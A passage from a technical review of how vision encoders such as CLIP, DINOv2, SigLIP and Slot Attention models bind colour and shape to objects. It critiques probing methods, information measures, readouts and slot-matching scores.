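The same loophole affects the measurement in bits. If we group the possible pictures by their counts, specifying the counts takes about 20.3 of the 32.9 bits, which leaves about 12.6 for the pairing. A perfect bag with counts would score about 62% on conditional binding information, well above the 42.4% that the best probe found in CLS. All 13.9 bits from CLS could in principle be information about counts. The probe with shared colour and shape weights doesn't rule this out, because a dot product can also compute the sum of a colour count and a shape count.

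The patch tokens pass this stricter test. Their attention probe leaves at most 3.1 bits of uncertainty about the objects, and knowing the counts as well cannot increase it. The tokens therefore carry at least 12.6 − 3.1 = 9.5 bits about pairing beyond the counts, three quarters of the 12.6 bits available.

The definition itself is easy to repair. In these pictures the objects determine the counts, since no object appears twice, so the identity also works with a count code *C* in place of *F*:

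*I*(*O*; *Z* | *C*) = *I*(*O*; *Z*) − *I*(*C*; *Z*)

Estimating this would require new probes for the counts. It would be simpler to generate pictures that all have the same counts. For instance, with exactly three objects of each colour and three of each shape, there are 297,200 arrangements for each attribute code, or 18.2 bits of information about pairing alone.

### A difference of two estimates

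Subtracting one probe's result from another's has a more general problem. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) notes that upper bounds on cross-entropy give neither an upper nor a lower bound on a difference of entropies. Here, a poor object probe makes the conditional score too low, but a poor attribute probe makes it too high, so a researcher could raise a model's score by training the attribute probe badly.

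For ColorShape, we can avoid the problem by leaving out the attribute probe. Someone who knows both *Z* and *F* is at least as certain about the objects as someone who knows only *Z*, so the object loss is also an upper bound on *H*(*O* | *Z*, *F*). It follows that

*I*(*O*; *Z* | *F*) ≥ *H*(*O* | *F*) − loss on objects

| Probe and input | Published estimate (bits) | Guaranteed minimum (bits) |
|---|---|---|
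| Linear, CLS | 0.3 | none |
| Quadratic, CLS | 12.5 | 10.9 |
| Deep network, CLS | 13.9 | 12.3 |
| Attention, patch tokens | 31.0 | 29.8 |

The two columns are close for the three stronger probes because their attribute losses are small, so the objection is correct in principle but has little effect on the main results. It matters more for the linear probes, whose object loss of 34.2 bits is higher than the 32.9 bits that a perfect bag would leave.

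### Vocabulary, occlusion and photographs

The remaining experiments use a different vector, which joins CLS to the average of the patch tokens. None of these experiments fixes the counts, so their scores may also include information unrelated to pairing.

Huang and colleagues tested CLIP on ColorShape pictures with vocabularies of one to seven colours and one to seven shapes. When all seven colours and all seven shapes are present, the uncertainty about how they pair reaches 47.7 bits. CLIP's share of the available bits falls as the vocabulary grows, though much more slowly than the number of possible scenes rises. The largest scenes can contain up to half of all possible objects, so a larger vocabulary also makes the pictures more crowded, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of vocabulary size from that of crowding.

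To test the effect of occlusion, the researchers lowered the camera in CLEVR scenes until objects hid one another. DINOv2-Large's score fell steadily from 7.6 bits to 5.8, or from 58.7% to 45.0% of the total. Some of this drop probably comes from missing evidence rather than failed binding. In the lowest view, a red cube almost entirely covers a grey one, and no model can encode a pairing that the picture doesn't show. The method assumes that every object is visible, so it counts both kinds of loss the same way.

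The final comparison includes Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with labelled objects and attributes. The researchers paired the 20 most frequent kinds of object with either 20 colours or 20 common attributes.

| Encoder | ColorShape, 7 colours and 7 shapes | CLEVR | Photographs, colours | Photographs, common attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 41.8% | 61.0% | 41.8% | 47.0% |
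| CLIP ViT-L/14, 224 pixels | 47.7% | 68.1% | 45.8% | 39.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 56.4% | 68.5% | 46.4% | 45.6% |

The higher-resolution version of CLIP does better on all four sets, which suggests that finer detail helps. The scores on photographs are less certain than the others. Nobody can count all the possible photographs, so the researchers estimated *H*(*O* | *F*) from how often each combination occurs, assuming that objects appear independently. But a photograph with a blue sky, for example, is more likely to have green grass. If the estimate is higher than the true entropy, even a perfect bag would get a positive score, because a probe can learn which pairings usually go together.

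A fixed list of attributes is also harder to apply to photographs. The method needs every attribute to be either present or absent, which suits eight distinct colours better than a continuous range of shades. It also depends on which attributes are chosen. In the paper's example, "human" can be an attribute alongside "chimpanzee", or an object made up of attributes such as "mammal" and "bipedal".

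### Why linear probes succeed on CLIP and nearly fail here

Koishigarina and colleagues also used linear probes, and named the colour of a given shape from CLIP's image vector with 96% accuracy. Their experiment otherwise differs from this one in almost every respect. Uselis and colleagues provide a useful third case because they tested a smaller DINOv2 on scenes with only two objects.

| | Koishigarina and colleagues | Uselis and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
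|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | CLIP ViT-L/14 | DINOv2-Base | DINOv2-Large |
| Objects per scene | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Task for the probe | Name the colour of a shape known to be present | Rank both objects above every absent one | Decide whether each of 64 objects is present |
| Score | Accuracy | Share of scenes ranked correctly | Bits beyond the attributes |
| Linear result | 96% on CLEVR | 97% on flat shapes, 92% on CLEVR, 79% on PUG:SPARE | 0.8% |

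The score accounts for some of the gap. When there is one bit to recover, a probe that is right 96% of the time, and always 96% confident, leaves 0.24 bits unresolved and so recovers 76% of the bit. Correcting for the mixture of probe families raises the other figure from 0.8% to about 9%, which is still well below 76%.

The choice of model is unlikely to explain the rest, since linear probes also found objects in DINOv2 when there were only two. After Uselis and colleagues subtracted the attribute vectors, new probes still found the right objects in 61% to 79% of scenes, so DINOv2's representations seem to include contributions specific to each combination of attributes, as CLIP's do. But memorisation may have helped here too, because the two CLEVR-style sets have only 576 scenes each, few enough for a linear probe on a 768-number vector to memorise. PUG:SPARE is larger and so harder to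 memorise, but its 79% is also the lowest of the three scores.

The task may matter more. Detecting an object is harder than naming the colour of one known to be there, because the probe needs a threshold that works in every scene. A probe that names a colour only has to give the right colour a higher score than the other seven. The ranking test is closer to detection, but it also compares scores within a scene, so it doesn't need a fixed threshold.

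The most likely explanation is that the scenes contain many objects with attributes in common. If a scene's vector were exactly a sum of object vectors, 64 of them would fit easily into DINOv2-Large's 1,024 numbers, and linear probes could read all 18 objects. The vector must therefore differ from such a sum in crowded scenes. The editing experiments suggest how, since replacing an object's vector often failed when the two objects shared an attribute. In ColorShape, each object shares its colour with about two and a half others on average, and its shape with about as many. Linear probes on CLIP's image vectors were also less accurate in more crowded scenes.

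A researcher could decide between these explanations by showing CLIP ViT-L/14 and DINOv2-Large the same pictures, always using the same eight colours and eight shapes. The scenes would grow from two objects to eight with no shared attributes, then stay at eight while the objects share more and more colours and shapes. Every scene would have a swap partner with the same colour and shape counts. The researcher would train linear probes on each summary vector to detect objects and to name the colour of an object given its shape, when only one object has that shape. Both tasks would be scored in accuracy and in bits.

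| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| CLIP succeeds with two objects and DINOv2 fails | The model |
| Both succeed with two objects and get worse as distinct objects are added | The number of objects |
| Both succeed with eight distinct objects and get worse when the objects share attributes | Shared attributes |
| Naming colours works, but detecting objects in the same vectors does not | The task |
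| Accuracy stays well above the no-binding ceiling while the measured bits fall to nearly zero | The score |

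## Patch tokens and the choice of readout

On DINOv2's patch tokens, an attention probe recovered 94.1% of the available binding information, more than twice what any probe recovered from the summary vector. With a grid of tokens, unlike a single vector, a system must determine which tokens describe the same object. If one patch carries information about colour and another about shape, the system can pair the two attributes only after determining that both patches cover the same object.

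### Which patches belong together

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether pretrained models carry this grouping. They call the property IsSameObject. It is 1 for two patches on the same object and 0 for two patches on different objects. Their photographs came from ADE20K, a dataset with outlines for the objects in each picture, and each photograph gave 1,369 patches. They took the tokens *x* and *y* of two patches from a frozen model and trained several kinds of probe to predict IsSameObject:

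- *Linear:* σ(*w* · *x* + *w* · *y* + *b*), which adds a score for each patch.
- *Quadratic:* σ(*x*ᵀ*Wy* + *b*), where the matrix *W* lets every entry of *x* interact with every entry of *y*.
- *Diagonal quadratic:* the same formula, but each entry of *x* interacts only with the matching entry of *y*.
- *Class-based:* a classifier gives each patch a probability for every class, such as "car" or "wall", and the score is the probability that the two patches have the same class. Another version uses labels for individual objects instead of classes.

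In DINOv2-Large, the full quadratic probe did best from the middle layers onward. It beat the class-based probe, which suggests that the tokens distinguish individual objects as well as kinds of object. It also beat the diagonal probe, which suggests that the signal is spread over combinations of entries.

A linear probe would do badly with any code, so its poor results don't support Li and colleagues' further inference that the model's own code is quadratic. Suppose a patch on object P adds *p* to the score and a patch on object Q adds *q*. Two patches on P score 2*p*, two patches on Q score 2*q*, and a mixed pair scores *p* + *q*, which is halfway between. Any threshold that accepts both same-object pairs therefore accepts the mixed pair.

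Most pairs of patches lie on different objects, so a probe that always predicts "different" is right 72.6% of the time. The table shows the best quadratic probe for each model and how much it reduces error compared with that baseline.

| Model | Best accuracy | Error reduction | Depth of best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7% | 51% | 1.00 |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5% | 54% | 0.82 |
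| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 64% | 0.78 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8% | 59% | 0.77 |
| ViT-Large, trained on ImageNet labels | 84.2% | 42% | 0.39 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 82.9% | 38% | 0.65 |
| MAE ViT-L | 76.3% | 14% | 0.13 |

MAE, a masked autoencoder, learns by reconstructing hidden patches of an image. It scores below the 77.2% that Li and colleagues got by thresholding the distance between two patch embeddings. They conclude that models acquire grouping from particular training objectives rather than automatically from the transformer architecture.

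Identical objects are a harder test, because neither appearance nor class can separate them. Li and colleagues made a picture with two identical red cars, a third red car of another make and a red boat, and applied the probe they had trained on photographs. In DINOv2-Large's early layers, the probe grouped patches with similar surfaces. In the middle layers it grouped patches from the same object, and in later layers it increasingly grouped all the red cars together. In a picture with just two identical cars and a boat, the scores for pairs with one patch on each car stayed near 0 until about layer 12 of 24, then rose, with a strong peak at 1 by the final layer.

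Li and colleagues suggest that the model uses position to keep duplicates apart and later discards it. They prove that self-attention would give identical outputs for two identical patches with the same position code, so only position can separate them. A linear probe's error in locating patches rose markedly at layer 21, which is consistent with the model discarding position. Accuracy on photographs peaks around layer 18, after the two cars have started to merge, perhaps because photographs seldom contain exact duplicates and objects can usually be told apart by class.

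In another picture, with four identical cars, they subtracted the tokens of one car from the matching tokens of the other three. The differences formed a separate cluster for each of those three cars. This is weaker evidence for a special code for objects, since the cars differed only in position and any code that records position could produce the same clusters.

To test whether the model uses the grouping signal, Li and colleagues took the part of each token that the quadratic probe reads at layer 18 and shuffled it among the patches of the image. They then trained new linear probes to outline objects. The average overlap between predicted and true outlines fell from 35.1% to 28.2% for individual objects and from 44.1% to 39.2% for regions of each class. The DINO training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. Shuffling any sizeable part of the tokens might do similar damage, so shuffling a random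 part of the same size would be a useful comparison.

In the opposite experiment, Li and colleagues replaced each patch's grouping signal with the average over its true object, which raised the overlap for individual objects to 37.0%. Some gain was likely because this edit uses the correct outlines. Attention weights were weakly correlated with the probe's scores in the middle layers (0.16 and 0.20). They acknowledge that they have not established a causal link between grouping and performance on later tasks.

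### From regions to attributes

Scenes A and B have the same outlines, so a perfect IsSameObject signal cannot tell them apart. It can help a system pair attributes, though. Let *r*ᵢ be the redness that token *i* carries, *s*ⱼ the squareness that token *j* carries, and *g*ᵢⱼ the grouping signal for the two patches. A detector for red squares could then compute

Σᵢ Σⱼ *r*ᵢ *s*ⱼ *g*ᵢⱼ

With correct grouping, this sum is positive for scene A and zero for scene B. If *g* were 1 for every pair of patches, the sum would become (Σ*r*ᵢ)(Σ*s*ⱼ), the total redness times the total squareness, which again treats the scene as a bag of attributes. If *g* were 1 only when *i* = *j*, the detector would find a red square only if a single token carried both its colour and its shape.

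Li and colleagues measured only *g*, so their experiments don't show how accurately the same tokens carry colour and shape, or whether the model ever combines all three.

### How far the grouping reaches

An overall accuracy near 90% could also hide large differences in accuracy between pairs of patches. Two patches of one object usually lie close together, so a probe can score well without linking distant patches of the same object. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the signal depends on distance. He trained probes on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, then tested them on same-object pairs at increasing distances, comparing only objects of similar size.

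In an early layer of DINOv3-Large, for objects of at least 64 patches, the probability of "same object" fell from 0.74 for patches less than 3 patch widths apart to 0.50 for those 22 to 32 apart. Smaller objects gave almost the same values at the same distances, so distance seems to matter more than size. Singal fits the decline with

*P*(same | *d*) = *a* e^(−*d*/λ) + *c*

where *d* is the distance, λ sets how quickly the signal fades and *c* is the level it settles at. On photographs from COCO, he found λ ≈ 5.5 patches and *c* ≈ 0.43 for DINOv3, and λ ≈ 7.6 and *c* ≈ 0.42 for CLIP. MAE's signal was close to chance there too. The decline appeared with three kinds of probe, although in DINOv3 its size ranged from 0.19 to 0.44 depending on the probe.

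Singal takes this consistency as evidence that the decline comes from the representation and not from the probe. However, all three kinds of probe were trained on pairs that were balanced between "same object" and "different object" but apparently not matched for distance. Distant patches in a photograph are less likely to share an object, and tokens carry information about position, so a good probe should assign a lower probability to "same object" as distance grows, even if the model groups near and far patches equally well. Training on pairs with matched distances would remove this cue.

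The level *c*, which Singal regards as a part of the signal that distance does not affect, is hard to interpret for a similar reason. A probe trained on balanced pairs should output about 0.5 when it detects no useful evidence, so a level of 0.43 means little without the probe's output for different objects at the same distance.

His result for objects of the same class is firmer. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes. The gap remained after he matched the pairs for distance or for object size. A simple threshold on cosine similarity had about half the gap (4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3), so similar appearance explains only part of the probe's gap. On COCO, the probe's gap was 10.5 points overall and 27.8 points for objects smaller than 24 patches.

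This weakness matters for binding because a grouping signal is most useful when a scene has two objects of the same kind in different colours. If a model merges two squares, it can't use the grouping to tell which one is red. Hidden parts seem to be less of a problem. When Singal compared objects of similar size, partly hidden objects were grouped about as well as fully visible ones. Without that control, the partly hidden objects scored 8 to 10 points higher.

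### Continuous outlines

People tend to see elements that form a smooth, continuous curve as parts of one object, a principle that Gestalt psychologists call continuity. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) tested whether vision transformers use this principle. Each image had two blobs, 5 to 12 pixels apart, that were identical in shape, colour and texture. They trained quadratic probes to predict whether two patches lay on the same blob, then tested the probes on new images and on two scrambled versions, one with every object patch rotated and the other with the patches shuffled within each blob.

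Across seven models, the probes reached 90% to 99% on intact blobs and 81% to 87% on the easier of the two scrambled versions. With open curves instead of blobs, the ranges were 87% to 97% and 75% to 81%. Always giving the same answer scores 50.1%, so most of the ability to separate the objects remains without continuous outlines. This is probably because patches of one object still lie near each other. The probes were trained only on intact images, so some of the drop may also come from the scrambled images being unfamiliar.

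Tartaglini and Lepori examined the models' attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention within each layer, to find where continuity has its effect. They slid one patch of a blob's outline out of line and measured how much attention it received from its neighbours. In some heads, mostly in the first four layers, the patch received the most attention when the outline joined up, and much less when it was in place but rotated. The heads' sensitivity was correlated across blobs, curves and ImageNet photographs, at 0.66 on average.

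Tartaglini and Lepori then disabled the five most sensitive heads in the layers before each probe by fixing their outputs at average values. Every model had at least one layer where this hurt the probe more on intact images than on scrambled ones. They call this evidence somewhat preliminary, because many models have more than five such heads, and some of the randomly chosen heads used for comparison probably track continuity too.

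MAE scored highest on the blobs, at 99.0%, although its larger version had scored 76.3% on photographs. Its tokens can evidently separate two objects in a simple image, so the low score on photographs cannot mean that MAE lacks grouping altogether. They may be worse at grouping the varied parts of a real object, such as a car's wheels and windows, which requires some knowledge of what belongs together. This is only a possible explanation, because the two studies used different model sizes and trained their probes on different images.

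### Reading one object out of a crowd

A classifier or retrieval system that uses one vector per image has to compress the patch tokens into that vector. In *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders*, Khajuria, Dias and colleagues (2024) found that this compression favours a picture's main subject. They used COCO photographs with one main object, such as a cat or a dog, and one secondary object, such as a chair or a couch. With the captioning model BLIP, a linear probe on CLS identified the main object in 91% of cases and the secondary one in 66%. A probe on the average of each object's own tokens identified the main object in 92% of cases and the secondary one in 81%. In CLIP's base model, CLS trailed the objects' own tokens by a similar margin for secondary objects, but in the larger version CLS did better than those tokens.

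Tokens from one object also predicted the identity of the other object well above chance, so a token may carry information about objects outside its own location. Khajuria and colleagues tested only which kinds of object were present, which can be decoded from a bag of features that doesn't bind them to particular objects.

Michalkiewicz and colleagues brought the comparison of readouts to colour and shape. They froze the image encoder SigLIP, which was trained on captioned images much as CLIP was, and changed only the step that turns its 729 patch tokens into one vector:

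- A *global readout* uses either the plain average of all the tokens or the encoder's own summary vector.
- A *foveated readout* is an attention probe with a single query *q*, which learns from the task's answers alone, without any labels for the target's location.
- An *oracle readout* receives the target's true region and averages the tokens that overlap it.

A small neural network then names the target's colour and shape from the resulting vector.

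Each scene has one target among 10 to 50 distractors of the same size. The target is red, yellow or purple, and is either a circle or an upright triangle, so there are six possible answers. The distractors include three kinds of lure, with one to three of each. If the target is a red circle, the lures are circles in orange, green or blue, triangles in those colours, and red objects of another shape, such as stars. The remaining distractors can have any of the six colours but are never circles or upright triangles. So only the target combines a target colour with a target shape.

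In the paired test, the researchers swap the target's colour, shape or both with those of other objects in the scene, and count a readout as correct only if it is right both before and after the swap.

| Readout | Target alone | 10–19 distractors | 40 or more distractors | Both members of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary vector | 100% | 61.9% | 42.2% | 3.2% |
| Average of all tokens | 100% | 65.7% | 44.8% | 3.5% |
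| Foveated | 99.6% | 99.1% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| Oracle | 100% | 99.8% | 99.1% | 99.3% |

Independent guesses would get both members right 2.8% of the time. Replacing the small network with linear probes gave almost the same results, as did using CLIP or SigLIP 2, a later version of SigLIP. The best global result was 8.7%, for CLIP's summary vector.

Although 3.5% is close to chance, the global readouts' answers are not random. They are correct on about half of the ordinary scenes, but when they are correct before a swap, they are correct after it less than one time in ten. A bag of attribute counts would produce much the same pattern, because the swap does not change the counts.

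Counting can also explain their scores on ordinary scenes. If the target is a circle, the scene has two to four circles and one to three upright triangles. Picking the more common shape from a bag, and guessing when there is a tie, gives the right shape 7 times in 9. The target and its colour lures also add two to four objects in the target's colour, so the same method can be used to pick among the three target colours. By a rough calculation, this gives the right colour about 90% of the time with 10 to 19 distractors and about two thirds of the time with 40 or more.

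Together, the two rules would get about 70% of the less crowded scenes right and a little over 50% of the most crowded ones. CLIP's summary vector scores about the same, at 73% and 52%, and the global readouts for SigLIP score lower. The effects of the lures also fit the two rules. The accuracy of the plain average rises from 38% to 67% as the number of lures with the target's shape increases from one to three, and falls from 67% to 42% as the number with the other shape increases from one to three. The accuracy of the foveated readout stays between 97% and 99% throughout.

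The global vectors may still contain some information about which attributes belong to which objects that this network could not learn to extract from 6,000 training scenes, since CLIP's summary vector does contain such information for scenes with only two objects.

### The nuisance-to-signal ratio

Michalkiewicz and colleagues offer an explanation for the global failure that does not depend on a probe. They measure how much a readout's vector changes when the target changes, compared with how much it changes when everything else does. After rescaling each entry of the vector to have the same spread, they compute:

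- *signal*, the average squared change per entry between the two members of a pair;
- *nuisance*, the average variance per entry across 16 versions of a scene that keep the target and the numbers of distractors and lures but redraw all the other objects.

The nuisance-to-signal ratio is the second divided by the first. For the plain average of tokens, it is 7.0 with 10 to 19 distractors and rises to 15.4 with 40 or more. It stays near 0.3 for the foveated readout and between 0.29 and 0.40 for the oracle.

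The two measures have different scales, because the squared difference between two independent draws is on average twice their variance. A ratio of 7 therefore means that the squared distance the vector moves is 14 times as large after redrawing the other objects as after editing the target.

The ratio can be high even when the pairing is present. Suppose a vector is an exact sum of independent object vectors, each with variance *v*. Redrawing *K* distractors gives a variance of about *Kv*. A swap replaces two object vectors, so the squared change is about 4*v* if the new vectors are unrelated to the old ones. The ratio is then about *K*/4, or 11 with 45 distractors, yet a linear probe could read every object from the sum if the object vectors pointed in sufficiently different directions. This is because the ratio averages over all directions in the vector, while a probe can ignore directions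 that carry only nuisance variation.

### Dilution and cancellation

Their argument for why averaging produces a high ratio starts from the number of patches an edit affects. If the edit changes *M* of the *N* tokens, and the average change in those *M* tokens is Δ*x*, the plain average changes by

Δ*z* ≈ (*M*/*N*) Δ*x*

The target is about 28 pixels wide and each patch is 14 pixels wide, so the target covers an area of about four patches. With *M* = 4 changed tokens out of *N* = 729, the average keeps about 0.55% of the change, and the squared signal shrinks by a factor of about 33,000. The foveated readout keeps a share equal to the attention on the changed tokens. If that attention were 80%, the change in the foveated readout would be about 146 times as large as the change in the average.

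Averaging makes the target harder to read out because it mixes in the other 725 tokens, which differ from scene to scene. It also shrinks the target's signal, but a probe can correct for that with larger weights. Attention reduces both effects by giving the target's tokens more weight and the others less.

The dilution formula assumes that nothing changes outside the target, but in these swaps, when a red target becomes yellow, a yellow object elsewhere becomes red. If each token were the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, the target's tokens would change by *u*(yellow) − *u*(red) and the other object's by *u*(red) − *u*(yellow). If the objects covered equal numbers of patches, these changes would cancel in the average, however large the objects were. Only the *w* terms for particular combinations would remain.

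A second task in the study has no such cancellation. All the objects are black, the target is half as wide as before, and the edit changes only the target's shape, from a circle to a triangle or the reverse. The global readouts got both members of 54% to 59% of pairs right, against 25% for guessing, while the foveated readout reached 94%. Only one scene in each pair contains a circle, so a bag of attributes could pass perfectly. The task therefore measures how well information about a small object survives the averaging, and does not test binding. The global readouts did much better here than on colour and shape, even with a smaller target. This would be expected if cancellation adds to the problem, but the task is also easier because it has only two possible answers instead of six.

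### Two animals in one photograph

Michalkiewicz and colleagues also built a test from real photographs with labelled objects. Each pair of questions is about two objects in one image that are the same kind but different colours. For example, one question asks for the colour of the upper animal and the other for the colour of the lower one. There are ten possible colours, and both answers must be right. A text encoder turns each question into a vector, and the foveated readout computes its query from that vector, so it can attend to different parts of the image for the two questions. The global readouts supply the same image vector for both questions.

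| Input | Both answers right |
|---|---|
| Independent guesses | 1.0% |
| Question only | 2.3% |
| Summary vector and question | 3.8% |
| Average of all tokens and question | 4.3% |
| Foveated readout and question | 17.0% |
| Oracle and question | 33.0% |

The foveated readout concentrated on about five of the 729 patches and placed an average of 62% of its weight on a single patch. With SigLIP 2, it reached 25%, compared with 38% for the oracle. Using the question to choose tokens clearly gives access to colours that a fixed image vector does not provide.

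The 17% is weaker evidence of binding than the result on synthetic scenes. A system with only a list of the three colours in a photograph could guess two different ones and get both answers right one time in six, or 16.7%. With only two colours in the photograph, it would succeed half the time. The global readouts scored far below these rates, so they did not give the classifier even a reliable list of colours. Some of the foveated readout's advantage may therefore come from representing colours more clearly.

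The oracle's 33% is also hard to interpret. The researchers attribute the low figure largely to inaccurate boxes, ambiguous colour names and the need to get two answers right. According to the main text, the oracle averages tokens from the original image, but according to the appendix, its input is the target's box, cropped and enlarged to fill the frame. If the appendix is correct, the encoder receives a magnified object, and 33% is not an upper limit on what the original tokens contain.

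### Whether attention does the pairing

The foveated readout may itself be joining colour to shape. Suppose its query is the sum of a part that responds to the target colours and a part that responds to the target shapes. The weight on a token is then proportional to

exp(*q*_colour · *x* + *q*_shape · *x*) = exp(*q*_colour · *x*) × exp(*q*_shape · *x*)

so attention multiplies the evidence for colour by the evidence for shape at each patch. The target scores highly on both, while each lure scores highly on only one. A model that kept a colour map and a shape map in separate entries of its tokens, and never combined them, could therefore pass the test.

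Michalkiewicz and colleagues reply that if such a small selector can recover the information, it must already have been in the frozen tokens. For the synthetic scenes, the selector is one query of 1,152 numbers, the same for every image. The oracle result supports this argument. The oracle chooses its tokens from the known region, so it doesn't need to search by colour or shape, and a linear probe on those tokens alone gets 99.3% of pairs right. The tokens over the target therefore identify its colour and shape reliably, despite the mixing between objects that Khajuria and colleagues found.

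This answers the claim that the readout created the information. It does not show whether the encoder had joined the two attributes, which it must have done to meet the stricter standard of Greff and colleagues.

A single patch covers only about a quarter of the target, so its pixels show the colour but only a fragment of the outline. This would make it especially informative to run the same readouts on raw pixels and on an untrained copy of SigLIP. If the foveated readout failed on both but succeeded on the trained tokens, the encoder would have learned during training to bring information about the whole shape to the patches that hold the colour.

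## Slot models: whether each slot holds one whole object

A slot model does the grouping that a patch grid leaves to later systems, and outputs one slot for each group. Most recent slot models build on the method introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020).

### How Slot Attention fills its slots

A small convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors that include position. Slot Attention then maps these vectors to *K* slots:

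1. Draw *K* starting slots at random from a single learned distribution.
2. Compute a score *M*ᵢⱼ for each location *i* and slot *j*, which is high when their vectors match.
3. At each location, turn the scores into shares that add up to 1 across the slots: *a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*M*ᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(*M*ᵢₗ)
4. For each slot, average the locations' vectors *v*ᵢ, weighted by the slot's shares: *m*ⱼ = Σᵢ *a*ᵢⱼ*v*ᵢ / Σᵢ *a*ᵢⱼ
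5. Update each slot from its average *m*ⱼ, using a small recurrent network with the same weights for every slot.
6. Go back to step 2, for three rounds in total.

The slots compete in step 3 because their shares of each location must add up to 1. If a location inside the red square has a score of 2 with slot 1 and 0 with slot 2, slot 1 gets 88% of it and slot 2 gets 12%. In ordinary attention, each slot's shares add up to 1 across locations instead, so several slots can all concentrate on the same object. When Locatello and colleagues tried that version, performance fell significantly. Repeating the process sharpens the division, because once slot 1 contains mostly features of the square, its scores rise at the square's other locations too. In the first round, a slot still covered parts of several objects, but by the second, slots had begun to specialise.

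Random starting values are also necessary. All slots share the same weights, so two slots that started with the same values would receive the same updates in every round and stay identical.

These steps don't define an object, and Locatello and colleagues point out that the module could also group colours or regions. The training task determines the grouping. In their unsupervised version, a decoder turns each slot into a picture and a mask, combines the pictures according to the masks, and learns to reproduce the original image. On CLEVR scenes with up to six objects, the masks scored 98.8% on the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which measures how well two groupings agree and is 0 for random groupings. The score was still 98.5% on greyscale images, so the model doesn't depend on colour to separate objects. But on a simpler dataset of puzzle pieces, one of five training runs cut the pictures into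 stripes.

ARI measures only the grouping of pixels, so even a perfect score doesn't show which attributes a slot contains.

### Merged, split and missing objects

Separate slots could solve the binding problem by design, but only if each slot covers a single object. If a slot covers the red square and the blue circle equally, averaging their attribute vectors gives the additive code again, and a blue square and a red circle would produce the same code. A merged slot can therefore be a bag of attributes for the objects it covers, even if the model separates every other object perfectly.

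Splitting an object across slots causes a different error. If one slot covers the left half of the red square and another covers the right half, both contain red but may lack enough of the outline to represent a square. A system that counts objects by counting slots would also count two red objects.

A slot model can also miss an object altogether. Spies, Russo and Shanahan (2022), in *Sparse Relational Reasoning with Object-Centric Representations*, tested how this affects a network that judges patterns among objects. On a task that requires all six objects in the picture, the network reached 85% accuracy with correct descriptions of the objects but only 59% with slots from Slot Attention. A related network using ordinary convolutional features reached 74%. Spies and colleagues attribute the low accuracy with slots partly to missing objects, and partly to slots describing objects individually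 while convolutional features can capture relations directly.

### The loophole in matching

The order of the slots is random, so a researcher has to decide which object each slot represents before checking its attributes. One way is to match each slot to the object its mask overlaps most. Another is to use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one assignment of slots to objects with the lowest total prediction error.

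The result depends on whether the researcher assigns slots to objects once for all attributes or separately for each attribute. Suppose the picture shows scene A, with its red square and blue circle, and probes decode "red, circle" from slot 1 and "blue, square" from slot 2.

| Matching rule | Slot 1 matched to | Slot 2 matched to | Colours right | Shapes right | Whole objects right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
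| Separate match for colour | red square | blue circle | 100% | not scored | not scored |
| Separate match for shape | blue circle | red square | not scored | 100% | not scored |
| One match, following colour | red square | blue circle | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| One match, following shape | blue circle | red square | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Matching colours and shapes separately, the researcher would report 100% for both, although neither slot describes an object in the picture. The two slots describe scene B perfectly. Separate matching only compares the list of predicted colours with the list of true colours, and likewise for shapes, so a bag of attributes with counts can always score 100%.

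Using a single match exposes the error, because average accuracy over colours and shapes falls to 50% and no whole object is correct. But a researcher who used the third row and reported only colour would still get 100%. The safest score therefore uses a single match and counts an object as correct only if all its attributes are correct.

Spies and colleagues kept a slot only if its attention mask had exactly one connected outline and did not cover too much of the image. They matched each remaining slot to one object using the centre of that outline, then trained probes on 20,000 of these slots. In flat scenes with six circles and squares, the probes on their larger encoder identified shape correctly for 96% of slots and colour for 91%.

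The paper doesn't report joint accuracy, but we can bound it because both scores use the same match. The probes got shape wrong for 4% of slots and colour wrong for 9%, so they got both right for at least 87% and at most 91%. This is good evidence that these slots hold the colour and shape of the same object.

The filter probably removes many of the slots that merge or split objects, so the 87% applies only to slots whose masks already look like one object. Matching errors can lower the score of a good slot. Spies and colleagues sometimes matched a slot to a neighbouring object because the masks were crude, mostly with their smaller encoder.

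### Scoring whole objects in CLEVR

Locatello and colleagues also trained Slot Attention with labels and scored this version on whole objects. A small network with the same weights for every slot predicts an object's shape, material, colour, size and position, and the probability that the slot contains an object. During training, the Hungarian algorithm pairs the predictions with the true objects.

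At test time, a prediction is correct only if the picture contains an object with exactly the predicted shape, material, colour and size, within a given distance of the predicted position. The score is average precision, which falls when the model misses objects or confidently fills extra slots with objects that aren't there. The scenes have three to ten objects, and position coordinates run from −3 to 3.

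| Distance allowed | Slot Attention | Baseline with slots in a fixed order |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 94.3% | 19.8% |
| 1 | 86.7% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 0.3% |
| 0.25 | 10.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.125 | 0.9% | 0.0% |

The first row already tests binding, because colour, shape, material and size all have to match even when position doesn't count. CLEVR has three shapes, two materials and two sizes, so a bag of attributes that listed the colours in a scene would still leave 12 possible combinations for each colour. Guesses based on the attribute counts could be right more than one time in twelve, but they would fall far short of 94.3% in scenes with many varied objects.

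This shows that slots can hold whole objects when training with labels requires it, but not that they do so after learning only to reconstruct images. The test also doesn't hold out any combinations of attributes. The four attributes have only 96 combinations, so the 70,000 training images almost certainly include all of them.

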